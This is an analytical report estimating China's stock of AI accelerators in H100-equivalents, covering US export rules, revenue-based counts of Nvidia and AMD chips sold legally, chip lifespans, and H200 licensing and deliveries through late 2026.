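# Estimating China's stock of AI accelerators and how concentrated it is

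## Accelerators, H100-equivalents and what counts as China's stock

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. It does many thousands of these in parallel, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known accelerators. AMD competes with it, Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

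The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. The size of China's stock is a measure of whether the policy works, and it limits what Chinese developers can build. No public register lists the chips. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by model, smugglers do not report their sales, and Huawei's output is known mostly from analysts' estimates. Researchers therefore have to infer the total, and their figures for the end of 2025 range from roughly two to three million "H100-equivalents". Part of that spread comes from the unit and from what each researcher chose to count.

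### What the chips do

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. Its total computation equals the number of chips multiplied by the rated speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation), and the duration of the run. A developer with twice the chips can finish in half the time or do twice the computation in the same time, provided the chips exchange data fast enough to stay busy.

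Inference, which means running a finished model for users, makes different demands on the chip. The model handles text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, and this stage depends on arithmetic speed. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading the model from memory again for each step. A model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can supply that model at most about 129 times a second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Operators partly get around this limit by generating tokens for many users in each pass, but speed still depends heavily on memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). Most leading accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and mounted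 right beside the processor.

### The chips, and when China could buy them

Four American rules explain most of the mix of Nvidia chips in China:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. This stopped sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed and had slower links.
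- October 2023: tighter limits on arithmetic speed stopped the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to fit under them and began shipping it in February 2024.
- April 2025: a new licence requirement stopped the H20 too. Washington partly relaxed this later in the year.
- January 2026: the Commerce Department opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, stayed outside the opening.

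Huawei does not need a US licence to sell its Ascend chips to Chinese buyers. US controls affect the production of these chips by restricting the supply of chipmaking equipment, processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The ratings below are nominal specifications. The 8-bit ratings of the A100 and the two Ascend 910 chips come from the methodology behind Epoch AI's chip-sales data. The memory bandwidths of those three chips come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and those of the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H20's bandwidth is Nvidia's rating. The Ascend 950 row uses the figures Huawei announced in September 2025, before the chip shipped.

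| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e (ratio by 8-bit speed) | Ratio to H100 by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia A800 | 624 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
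| Nvidia B200 | 4,500–5,000 | 8.0 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 1.6 | 0.28–0.40 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 | 3.2 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | about 1,000 | 1.6–4.0, by version | about 0.5 | 0.5–1.2 |

The B200 has a range because it is about 10% faster inside Nvidia's GB200 systems, where most B200s ship, than as a standalone chip. The 910B has a range because it comes in several variants with different ratings. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit figure for the 910C and assumed twice the 16-bit speed, so the ratio for China's most important domestic chip is partly a guess.

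### The H100-equivalent

Adding a B200 to an H20 as "two chips" would tell a reader very little, so most researchers convert to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that many other estimates draw on, defines the unit this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"Dense" excludes the higher ratings that makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because AI companies now use them widely in both training and serving. The choice usually has little effect on the ratio between chips, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of most chips. At 16 bits the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and the H100 989 trillion, the same 0.32 ratio as at 8 bits. The choice matters more at 4 bits, which the Blackwell chips support and the H100 does not. SemiAnalysis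 lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about four and a half times the H100's 8-bit speed.

How many H100s an H20 is equivalent to depends on which specification is compared. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on China and technology, puts Chinese purchases at 1,495,352 H20s, or 223,658 H100e at a ratio of just under 0.15. By memory bandwidth, the ratio is 1.19, because the H20 delivers 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 delivers 3.35. The same chips then count as about 1.79 million H100e, eight times as many.

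Bandwidth alone overstates the H20's performance, because processing the prompt also depends on arithmetic speed. In a small test on the developer site BestHub, which ran a 13-billion-parameter model on single chips, the H20 took longer than the H100 to produce its first token but generated later tokens faster. Its average throughput was 1.1 times the H100's. The test is weak evidence about today's much larger systems, but even a ratio of 1.1 would make the H20s equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s for that kind of work.

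The unit can also change which source of chips looks largest. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 499,000 H100e by arithmetic speed. That is more than twice the total for all the H20s, but the H20s have nearly three times the total memory bandwidth of the 910Cs. Any claim about whether domestic chips have overtaken imports therefore needs a stated unit.

H100e is the better of the two measures for training, since a training run is mostly arithmetic. But it doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips. An H800 counts as a full H100 even though Nvidia slowed its links to comply with the 2022 rule, and slow links hurt most when thousands of chips work on one model. H100e also leaves out software and reliability, which matter especially for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy.

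A measure of inference capacity has to include memory, and bandwidth is only the simplest way to do that. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300, the 2025 version of Blackwell in Nvidia's large systems, equals eight H200s, although its 8-bit speed is only two to three times as high. The index describes potential throughput, and when Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated figure.

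Counting in serving units improves China's position relative to the H100, because the H20 gains so much. It may worsen China's position relative to the rest of the world, because Blackwell chips gain too and the mainland has had to get its B200s through smugglers. By mid-2026 Blackwell made up about 73% of the world's serving capacity on Li's index, but only 50% of its 8-bit speed. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world serving capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, and a buyer confined to older designs misses most of that difference.

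### Sold, owned, working, usable

Public debate tends to treat "China's chips" as one number. At least four different quantities go by that name.

Chips sold are the easiest to estimate because company accounts contain evidence of sales. Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered and that are ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have since failed or gone out of service. This inflates the Chinese figure only slightly, even though many of the A100s and A800s there are several years old. Those two models make up about 100,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count, so even if all of them had failed, the total inside China would fall by only about 6%.

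A count of chips owned assigns each chip to whoever holds it as an asset. A Chinese company can own accelerators in Malaysia through a subsidiary, and the chips in a Chinese data centre may belong to a telecom carrier that rents them to someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes how much computing capacity exists, who owns it and who uses it, and Epoch AI now keeps a separate database for each.

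Developers can only use chips that are installed and working. There are fewer of these than chips sold, but the size of the gap is hard to observe from outside. Delivered chips can't be used until the buildings, power and networking for them are ready. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support, and ChinaTalk regards it as an open question how well other engineers can repair them.

Chips usable from China include those abroad that Chinese customers access over the internet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) therefore warns that a large system's location does not establish who uses it. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1.03 million accessed remotely, mostly in South-East Asia, and about 1.8 million inside China.

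Counting remote access seems to explain most of the gap between two published estimates of China's share. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, which includes remote access, is 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. Without remote access, ChinaTalk's share drops to 9%. The 9% and 10% figures cover somewhat different periods, so the comparison is rough.

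The mainland stock means all accelerators physically in mainland China, regardless of who owns them or how they arrived. Offshore compute means accelerators outside the mainland that Chinese companies rent or own through subsidiaries. The mainland stock is the better measure of whether export controls keep chips out of the country, but an estimate of what Chinese developers can train and serve must also include offshore compute.

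### How to read the estimates

Most of these numbers come from Monte Carlo estimates, which turn uncertain inputs into a range of results. For example, if a chip brought in $12 billion at an average price between $10,000 and $15,000, the seller shipped between 800,000 and 1.2 million of them. Real estimates have many uncertain inputs, such as revenue, the share of each model and prices in each year. The researcher gives each input a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each and calculates the result. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for smuggled chips. The median is the middle result. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results, so the researcher sees a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it.

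A typical entry in the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* is 147,645 A100s sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2022, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482. Epoch AI leaves many figures unrounded because they then add up slightly more accurately, not because they are precise to the last digit. ChinaTalk's figure of 1,495,352 H20s should be read as "about 1.5 million".

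Wide intervals are usually lopsided. For chips smuggled into China through 2025, Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is a little under half the median and the high end is a little over twice it, so the estimate is best read as 660,000, give or take a factor of about two. The midpoint of the range, 945,000, is far too high as a central estimate.

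The interval covers only the uncertainty that the researcher put into the model, which can leave out a lot, as two of Epoch AI's estimates show. Its revenue model gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed. Epoch AI first put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, inferring it largely from data centres, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Smugglers won't disclose their figures, and new evidence can shift the whole estimate of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme.

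Intervals also can't be added the way medians roughly can. ChinaTalk's range for chips smuggled over two years, 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, runs from the sum of the two yearly low ends to the sum of the two high ends. If the errors in the two years are independent, both years will fall below their low ends only about one time in 400, so the combined range is wider than a true 90% interval. If both years share an error, such as a wrong assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected, the summed range is closer to a true 90% interval.

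## Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally up to April 2025

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's stock because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue every quarter. ChinaTalk estimates these purchases at a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 395,000 to 570,000, and has more confidence in this figure than in any other part of its total. The figure is meant to cover deliveries from the A100's release in 2020 until the licence rule of April 2025, so it excludes the H200.

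Researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by price. Most of the uncertainty is about each model's share of that revenue and the price buyers paid per chip.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a calculation that comes down to this:

chips = computing revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

An estimate for the H20 can start from Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $115.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025). Subtracting revenue from networking equipment such as cables and switches, which Nvidia reports separately, leaves $102.3 billion. Software and cloud services make up another 1–5%, which a rough calculation can ignore.

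Nvidia did not publish H20 sales for 2024, but Epoch AI estimates them at $13.3 billion, or about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue. It inferred this share from China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which was also about 13%, because the H20 was the chip Nvidia had designed for China.

The price comes from press reports. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, with central values of about $12,200 and $11,400.

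For the last few months there is no need to guess the revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, all of it from before the licence rule. The whole calculation, using central values, looks like this:

| Period | H20 sales | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion × 13% = $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1.09 million |
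| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion (disclosed) | $11,400 | 0.40 million |
| Total | $17.9 billion | | 1.49 million |

The sales total matches the "almost 18 billion dollars" in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling that mentions the legal trade in a note. The chip count nearly matches the 1,495,352 in Epoch AI's quarterly data. Such a close match is partly luck, since the full model works quarter by quarter and draws its inputs at random.

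The main weakness of this estimate is uncertainty about the H20's price. The same revenue corresponds to about 1.2 million chips if every H20 sold at the top of the price range, and about 1.8 million if every one sold at the bottom.

Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of the revenue pays for other components. Epoch AI cites a cost breakdown in which a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But other companies assemble most of the servers, and Epoch AI thinks the effect on Nvidia's average revenue per chip is much smaller. It widens its price ranges to allow for this. If server parts made up 10% of H20 revenue and the prices above were for bare chips, the count would drop to about 1.35 million.

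The 13% figure is China's share of all Nvidia revenue, including gaming chips, which may differ from the H20's share of data-centre computing revenue. This is less of a concern because the $4.6 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia disclosed for early 2025, a quarter of all H20 sales, was also about 13% of that period's computing revenue.

Other published counts agree. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated 2024 shipments at about one million H20s, worth over $12 billion. Blablová and Rahman also give roughly one million Nvidia chips legally delivered to China in 2024, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures for that year add up to 963,000. Their agreement is only mild support, because the analysts may well have started from the same revenue and reported prices.

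Epoch AI's data include 17,168 H20s in the third quarter of 2025, although Nvidia sold none in China after April. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a newsletter article on Nvidia's results, the company sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China in the quarter that ended in July. At $11,400 each, that is about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter evenly over the calendar, which would put about 17,000 of them in July. So its count of China's H20s very probably includes some 57,000 that Nvidia sold elsewhere, a small error of about 4% of the H20s, or 8,500 H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges this simplification, puts the sales at about $500 million and considers the effect negligible.

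### The count by model

The table below gives ChinaTalk's chip counts. The sales figures are those counts multiplied by Epoch AI's central price estimates, except for the H20 figure, which comes from the calculation above, and the MI308X figure, which is AMD's own.

| Chip | Period of legal sale assumed | Chips | H100e | Approximate sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 | $2.4 billion |
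| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | about 3,000 | 582 | $0.03 billion |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 | $1.5 billion |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 | $3.5 billion |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | $17.9 billion |
| AMD MI308X | to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 | $0.4 billion |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 | about $26 billion |

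ChinaTalk's counts of A800, H800 and H20 chips exactly match the sums of Epoch AI's quarterly medians, so the two sources provide only one estimate, and their agreement is not evidence that it is right.

Nvidia has apparently never published separate revenue for the A800 or the H800. Epoch AI infers both from China's 19% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the two chips were legal. The split between them is partly guesswork, but moving $1 billion from one to the other would change the national total by only 8,000 H100e. A billion dollars bought about 82,000 A800s, equivalent to 26,000 H100e, or about 34,000 H800s, equivalent to 34,000 H100e.

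The October 2023 rule had a much larger effect on how much computing power the money bought. Chinese buyers got 155,000 H100e for about $5 billion spent on A800s and H800s, then 224,000 H100e for nearly $18 billion spent on H20s. A dollar spent on H20s bought about 40% as much arithmetic speed as a dollar spent on the earlier chips. The loss was smaller for inference because the H20 has high memory bandwidth.

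The MI308X row in the table is based on a single disclosure. AMD reported $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, and Epoch AI divides that by $12,000 per chip. The $390 million covers the whole year, so some or all of these chips may have arrived after April 2025. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the chip in large numbers, and that the April rule led to an $800 million charge at AMD.

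The conversion to H100e also looks doubtful. ChinaTalk calls the MI308X AMD's counterpart to the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 of an H100, more than four times the H20's ratio, although both chips had to meet the same export limits. At the H20's ratio, the 32,500 MI308X chips would equal about 5,000 H100e, and total legal purchases would fall to about 446,000 H100e.

### Why the A100 count is the weakest

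Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so estimating how many went to China requires assuming a Chinese share of global sales, whereas nearly all H20s can be assigned to China because Nvidia designed them for that market. Epoch AI puts China's share of A100 sales between 10% and 20%, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two. Its Nvidia data also start only in 2022, but the A100 first shipped in June 2020.

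ChinaTalk's figure of 198,000 A100s is possible. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 589,000 A100s worldwide between February and September 2022. If 15% went to China, that accounts for 88,000. The other 110,000 would have to come from 2020 and 2021, which at the same share implies worldwide sales of about 730,000 in those 19 months. That is roughly half the monthly pace of 2022, which is plausible for a new chip in a growing market, but nobody has shown that Nvidia sold that many.

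A rough check on the 15% comes from Nvidia's 2022 estimate that the new restrictions put up to $400 million of quarterly sales at risk, as reported by the technology news site TechYes (2022). At about $12,000 per chip, that is 33,000 A100s a quarter, or 15% of the 215,000 that Epoch AI counts worldwide in the third quarter of 2022. The $400 million was an upper limit and may include complete servers, so the actual number of chips was probably somewhat lower.

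The A100 also seems to explain most of the gap between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's median of 400,000 H100e for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022. ChinaTalk's total is about 63,000 H100e higher. AMD's chips account for 22,000 of that, and the remaining 41,000 matches the A100s that would have reached China before 2022, allowing for rounding. The A800, H800 and H20 add up to 378,000 H100e in both estimates. Adding 15% of the A100s sold worldwide from February to September 2022, or 28,000 H100e, gives 406,000, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

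So the two totals are compatible. ChinaTalk's 460,000 is the better figure for all legal purchases, and 400,000 is the better figure for Nvidia chips from 2022 onwards. Even if the true number of A100s were twice the estimate, the total would rise only to about 525,000, which is still inside ChinaTalk's interval.

### Ordering ahead of the rules

A company that expects a ban has good reason to buy early, as Chinese chipmakers did with HBM. A stockpile of finished Nvidia chips is easier to count than one of HBM because sales figures already include it.

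The quarterly figures don't show clearly whether buyers rushed to stock up before the October 2023 rule. Epoch AI estimates that H800 sales rose from 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, just before the ban. But production of this whole generation of chips was growing quickly, and worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 rose by almost the same proportion, 72% against 76% for the H800. The estimate also starts from an average Chinese share over the period, so it would probably smooth out any rush.

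The evidence for early 2025 is better because it comes from Nvidia. The company delivered $4.6 billion of H20s and could not ship another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended. The total would have been $7.1 billion, compared with about $4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 on Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit*. Nvidia does not name its largest customers in its filings, so these sums cannot be divided among buyers.

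Demand therefore rose steeply just before the rule, which could reflect either stockpiling or ordinary growth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites the analyst Claus Aasholm, who found H20 sales growing by 50% every quarter. At that rate, sales starting at $4 billion would reach $6 billion and then $9 billion, not far from Nvidia's $7.1 billion and $8 billion. Nvidia's accounts alone can't show how much of the demand came from fear of a ban.

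Many of the H20s Nvidia expected to sell in China never arrived. Nvidia said in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the rule gave it no grace period to sell its inventory. At $11,400 each, the $2.5 billion and $8 billion of lost sales correspond to about 920,000 H20s (138,000 H100e), more than 60% of the number Nvidia had delivered since the chip's launch. Counting orders or planned sales instead of deliveries would give a total of 2.4 million H20s, but the correct figure is about 1.5 million.

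Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The charge reflects what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on chips and parts, so adding it to the lost sales would count many of the same chips twice.

Most of the undelivered H20s stayed out of China for the rest of 2025. The US lifted its restriction in July, but Epoch AI notes that China then restricted imports of the chip. The number of legally bought chips in China at the end of 2025 is therefore almost the same as in April, unless AMD's chips arrived after April.

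Stockpiling makes annual figures hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's data, the chips made for China come to about 146,000 H100e in 2023, 144,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. The 2025 total is a poor guide to what Chinese companies would have bought in a normal year, because nearly all of those chips arrived before the middle of April. Multiplying the first quarter of 2025 by four gives 217,000, but that isn't a good guide either, because the quarter's purchases included stockpiling.

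A cumulative count avoids this problem because it includes each delivered chip once, regardless of when it arrived. Early buying can still make the stock larger, since chips delivered before a ban might otherwise never have come, and the count correctly includes them. It would be a mistake to extend the growth rate of the last months before a ban into the following year.

### Whether the early chips still work

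The cumulative count includes chips that have since failed. Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia accelerator typically lasts three to six years. As of October 2026, the A100s that China bought legally are at least four years old, and the oldest are over six. The A800s and H800s are about three to four years old, and almost all the H20s are less than three.

The effect of this depends on the true lifespan within that range. If every chip failed after exactly three years, all the A100s, A800s and H800s would be gone by the end of 2026, and only about 245,000 of the 463,000 H100e would remain. With a lifespan of five years, China would lose the A100s from before 2022, about 35,000 H100e on the 15% assumption above, leaving roughly 430,000. With six years, it would lose only the A100s from the second half of 2020.

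Some evidence suggests that A100s stayed in use after the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* cites a Financial Times report that four small Chinese providers were renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, or 75 cents per chip. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At an assumed electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for one A100 costs about 8 cents an hour, so an owner who can charge close to 75 cents has little reason to switch off a working chip, even an old one.

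The report does not prove that the legally bought chips survived. The Financial Times took the low prices as a sign of widespread smuggling, so some of those A100s may have arrived after the ban. Rental offers also don't show how many other chips have failed. Still, a three-year lifespan looks too short when owners can earn so much more than the cost of power. Epoch AI also believes many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service. For late 2026, 400,000 to 450,000 H100e seems a reasonable estimate of the legally bought chips that still work, though no one has surveyed them.

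## H200 licences, deliveries and the chips held in Hong Kong

Since April 2025, the main legal addition to these older chips has been Nvidia's H200, which needs permission from both Washington and Beijing. One H200 counts for nearly seven H20s in H100e, so even modest deliveries matter. Between December 2025 and November 2026, press reports put China's H200s at anywhere from 20,000 to over two million, but most counted orders, licences or permissions rather than deliveries. Probably between 30,000 and 60,000 had reached the mainland through approved sales by early November 2026.

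### Washington's permission and the January rule

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each chip must pass through the United States on its way to China so that the government can inspect it and collect a 25% duty.

The announcement added no chips to the stock, but reports of large orders followed. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, which relays reporting by Reuters, put Chinese orders at more than two million H200s and the planned price at about $27,000 each. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, including 100,000 GH200s, which combine the accelerator with an ordinary processor. It told Chinese clients that it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February, according to Business Standard's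 *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Beijing had not yet approved any purchases, and Nvidia had made no deliveries by mid-February.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, BIS considers each application to sell the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and similar chips to China on its merits, instead of presuming that it will refuse. The main conditions are that sales to China must not reduce supply to American customers and that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers (Financial Express, 2026). According to a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the buyer must also screen its own customers, and an independent American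 laboratory must test the chips.

The 50% limit is hard to convert into a number of chips without sales figures for each model, so the licences are more informative.

### Who received licences

The US government normally keeps export licences confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published these on 19 November 2026. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868. The table combines the company figures in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) with those in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The last row is the remainder.

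| Buyer | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba (online retail and cloud) | 75,000 | none | 75,000 |
| Baidu (search) | split unknown | split unknown | 43,000 |
| BYD (cars) | split unknown | split unknown | 4,000 |
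| Other buyers | split unknown | split unknown | about 358,000 |

At least 225,000 of the 879,868 chips BIS had licensed by May were AMD's, so at most about 655,000 were H200s. Counting the full total as H200s overstates the number licensed by at least a third.

The licences also help reconcile conflicting reports about how many chips each company could buy. In May, Reuters reported that about ten companies had clearance for up to 75,000 H200s each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* names JD.com, Lenovo and Foxconn among them. The 75,000 figure also appears in the committee's data, where it seems to apply to each supplier separately, so Tencent could get 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Not every company received the full amount, so multiplying ten companies by 75,000 gives too many H200s. Lenovo and Foxconn also build servers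 for other companies, so some of the chips licensed to them may have been meant for buyers that had their own licences.

In August, the Financial Times reported a higher limit of 100,000 H200s per company. BIS may have raised the limit after May, or the newspaper's sources may have been rounding or counting differently. The licences are the better evidence for the period up to May.

Even the full licensed amount would have covered only part of the demand. ServerNews cites a report that ByteDance planned to spend about $14.3 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it. At $27,000 each, 75,000 H200s would cost about $2 billion.

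A licence alone is not enough to count a chip in China's stock. The orders that Hindustan Times described are marked "not shipped" in the committee's data, which agrees with Reuters' report in May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s.

### What Beijing approved

Beijing's permission was harder to get. In January, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, with the first shipments going to three unnamed internet companies. By May, the approved buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Engadget gives two possible reasons besides support for domestic chipmakers: unspecified changes on the American side, and fear that chips passing through US territory could contain hidden vulnerabilities.

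In July, officials made a smaller offer, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited purchases. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, attributes this to the technology publication The Information. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to use them for training and favour Chinese chips for inference, which would protect much of the market for domestic chipmakers.

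The January and July figures should not be added. The July offer seems to have replaced the January one, because the imports agreed in January had not happened. Both figures are amounts Beijing was prepared to allow, and actual imports remained far below either.

The Financial Times reported that by August Beijing also wanted companies to keep the H200s outside the mainland, although they could ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says this restriction covered most of each company's allowance.

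### What reached the mainland

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. On 18 August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) adds that a few other companies expected similar quantities soon.

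In early November, one of Reuters' sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the past few months. This probably includes the lots that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. If "several" means three to six companies, the total is 30,000 to 60,000 H200s, equal to the same number of H100e, or about 2–3% of ChinaTalk's count for the mainland at the end of 2025. The estimate depends on one anonymous source and on the meaning of "several", so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also leaves out the small quantities that reached the mainland through intermediaries, and any MI325Xs, which have no comparable delivery figure.

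High prices on the mainland support a low estimate of H200 deliveries, because buyers would be unlikely to pay them if hundreds of thousands of the chips had crossed the border. CNA reports that by the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, although the price includes the rest of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a lower price in a university procurement result of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each, still more than twice the $27,000 that Nvidia had planned to charge.

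### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

In the same report, Reuters cited two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Reuters did not identify the owners or establish whether or when Nvidia had sold the chips.

Nvidia's revenue is the best available check on the figure of 600,000 chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the planned price of $27,000 each, that would have paid for only about 89,000 chips. If it had paid for 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, about a seventh of the planned price.

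The number of H200s sold that quarter may be lower still. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that Nvidia could also sell the H20, another Hopper chip, and Nvidia did not split the revenue between the two. The $2.4 billion would also cover fewer chips, about 71,000, if Nvidia charged buyers for the 25% duty on top of the $27,000 and counted it as revenue.

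Earlier sales can't explain the difference. Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by May and very few by July, and its previous quarter ended on 26 July. The missing $13.8 billion would have been about 16% of the $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for that quarter. Later sales are unlikely to explain it either, because the Reuters report came only about two weeks after the October quarter ended.

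So the 600,000 are almost certainly not chips that Chinese companies have bought from Nvidia and left in storage. They could be unsold chips belonging to Nvidia or server makers. Nvidia's inventory in December 2025, excluding GH200s, was also about 600,000. But chips shipped legally to Hong Kong have to pass through the United States first, because US export controls have treated the city as part of China since 2020. At the planned price, the duty on 600,000 chips would be about $4 billion, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay that before finding buyers whom Beijing would allow to import them.

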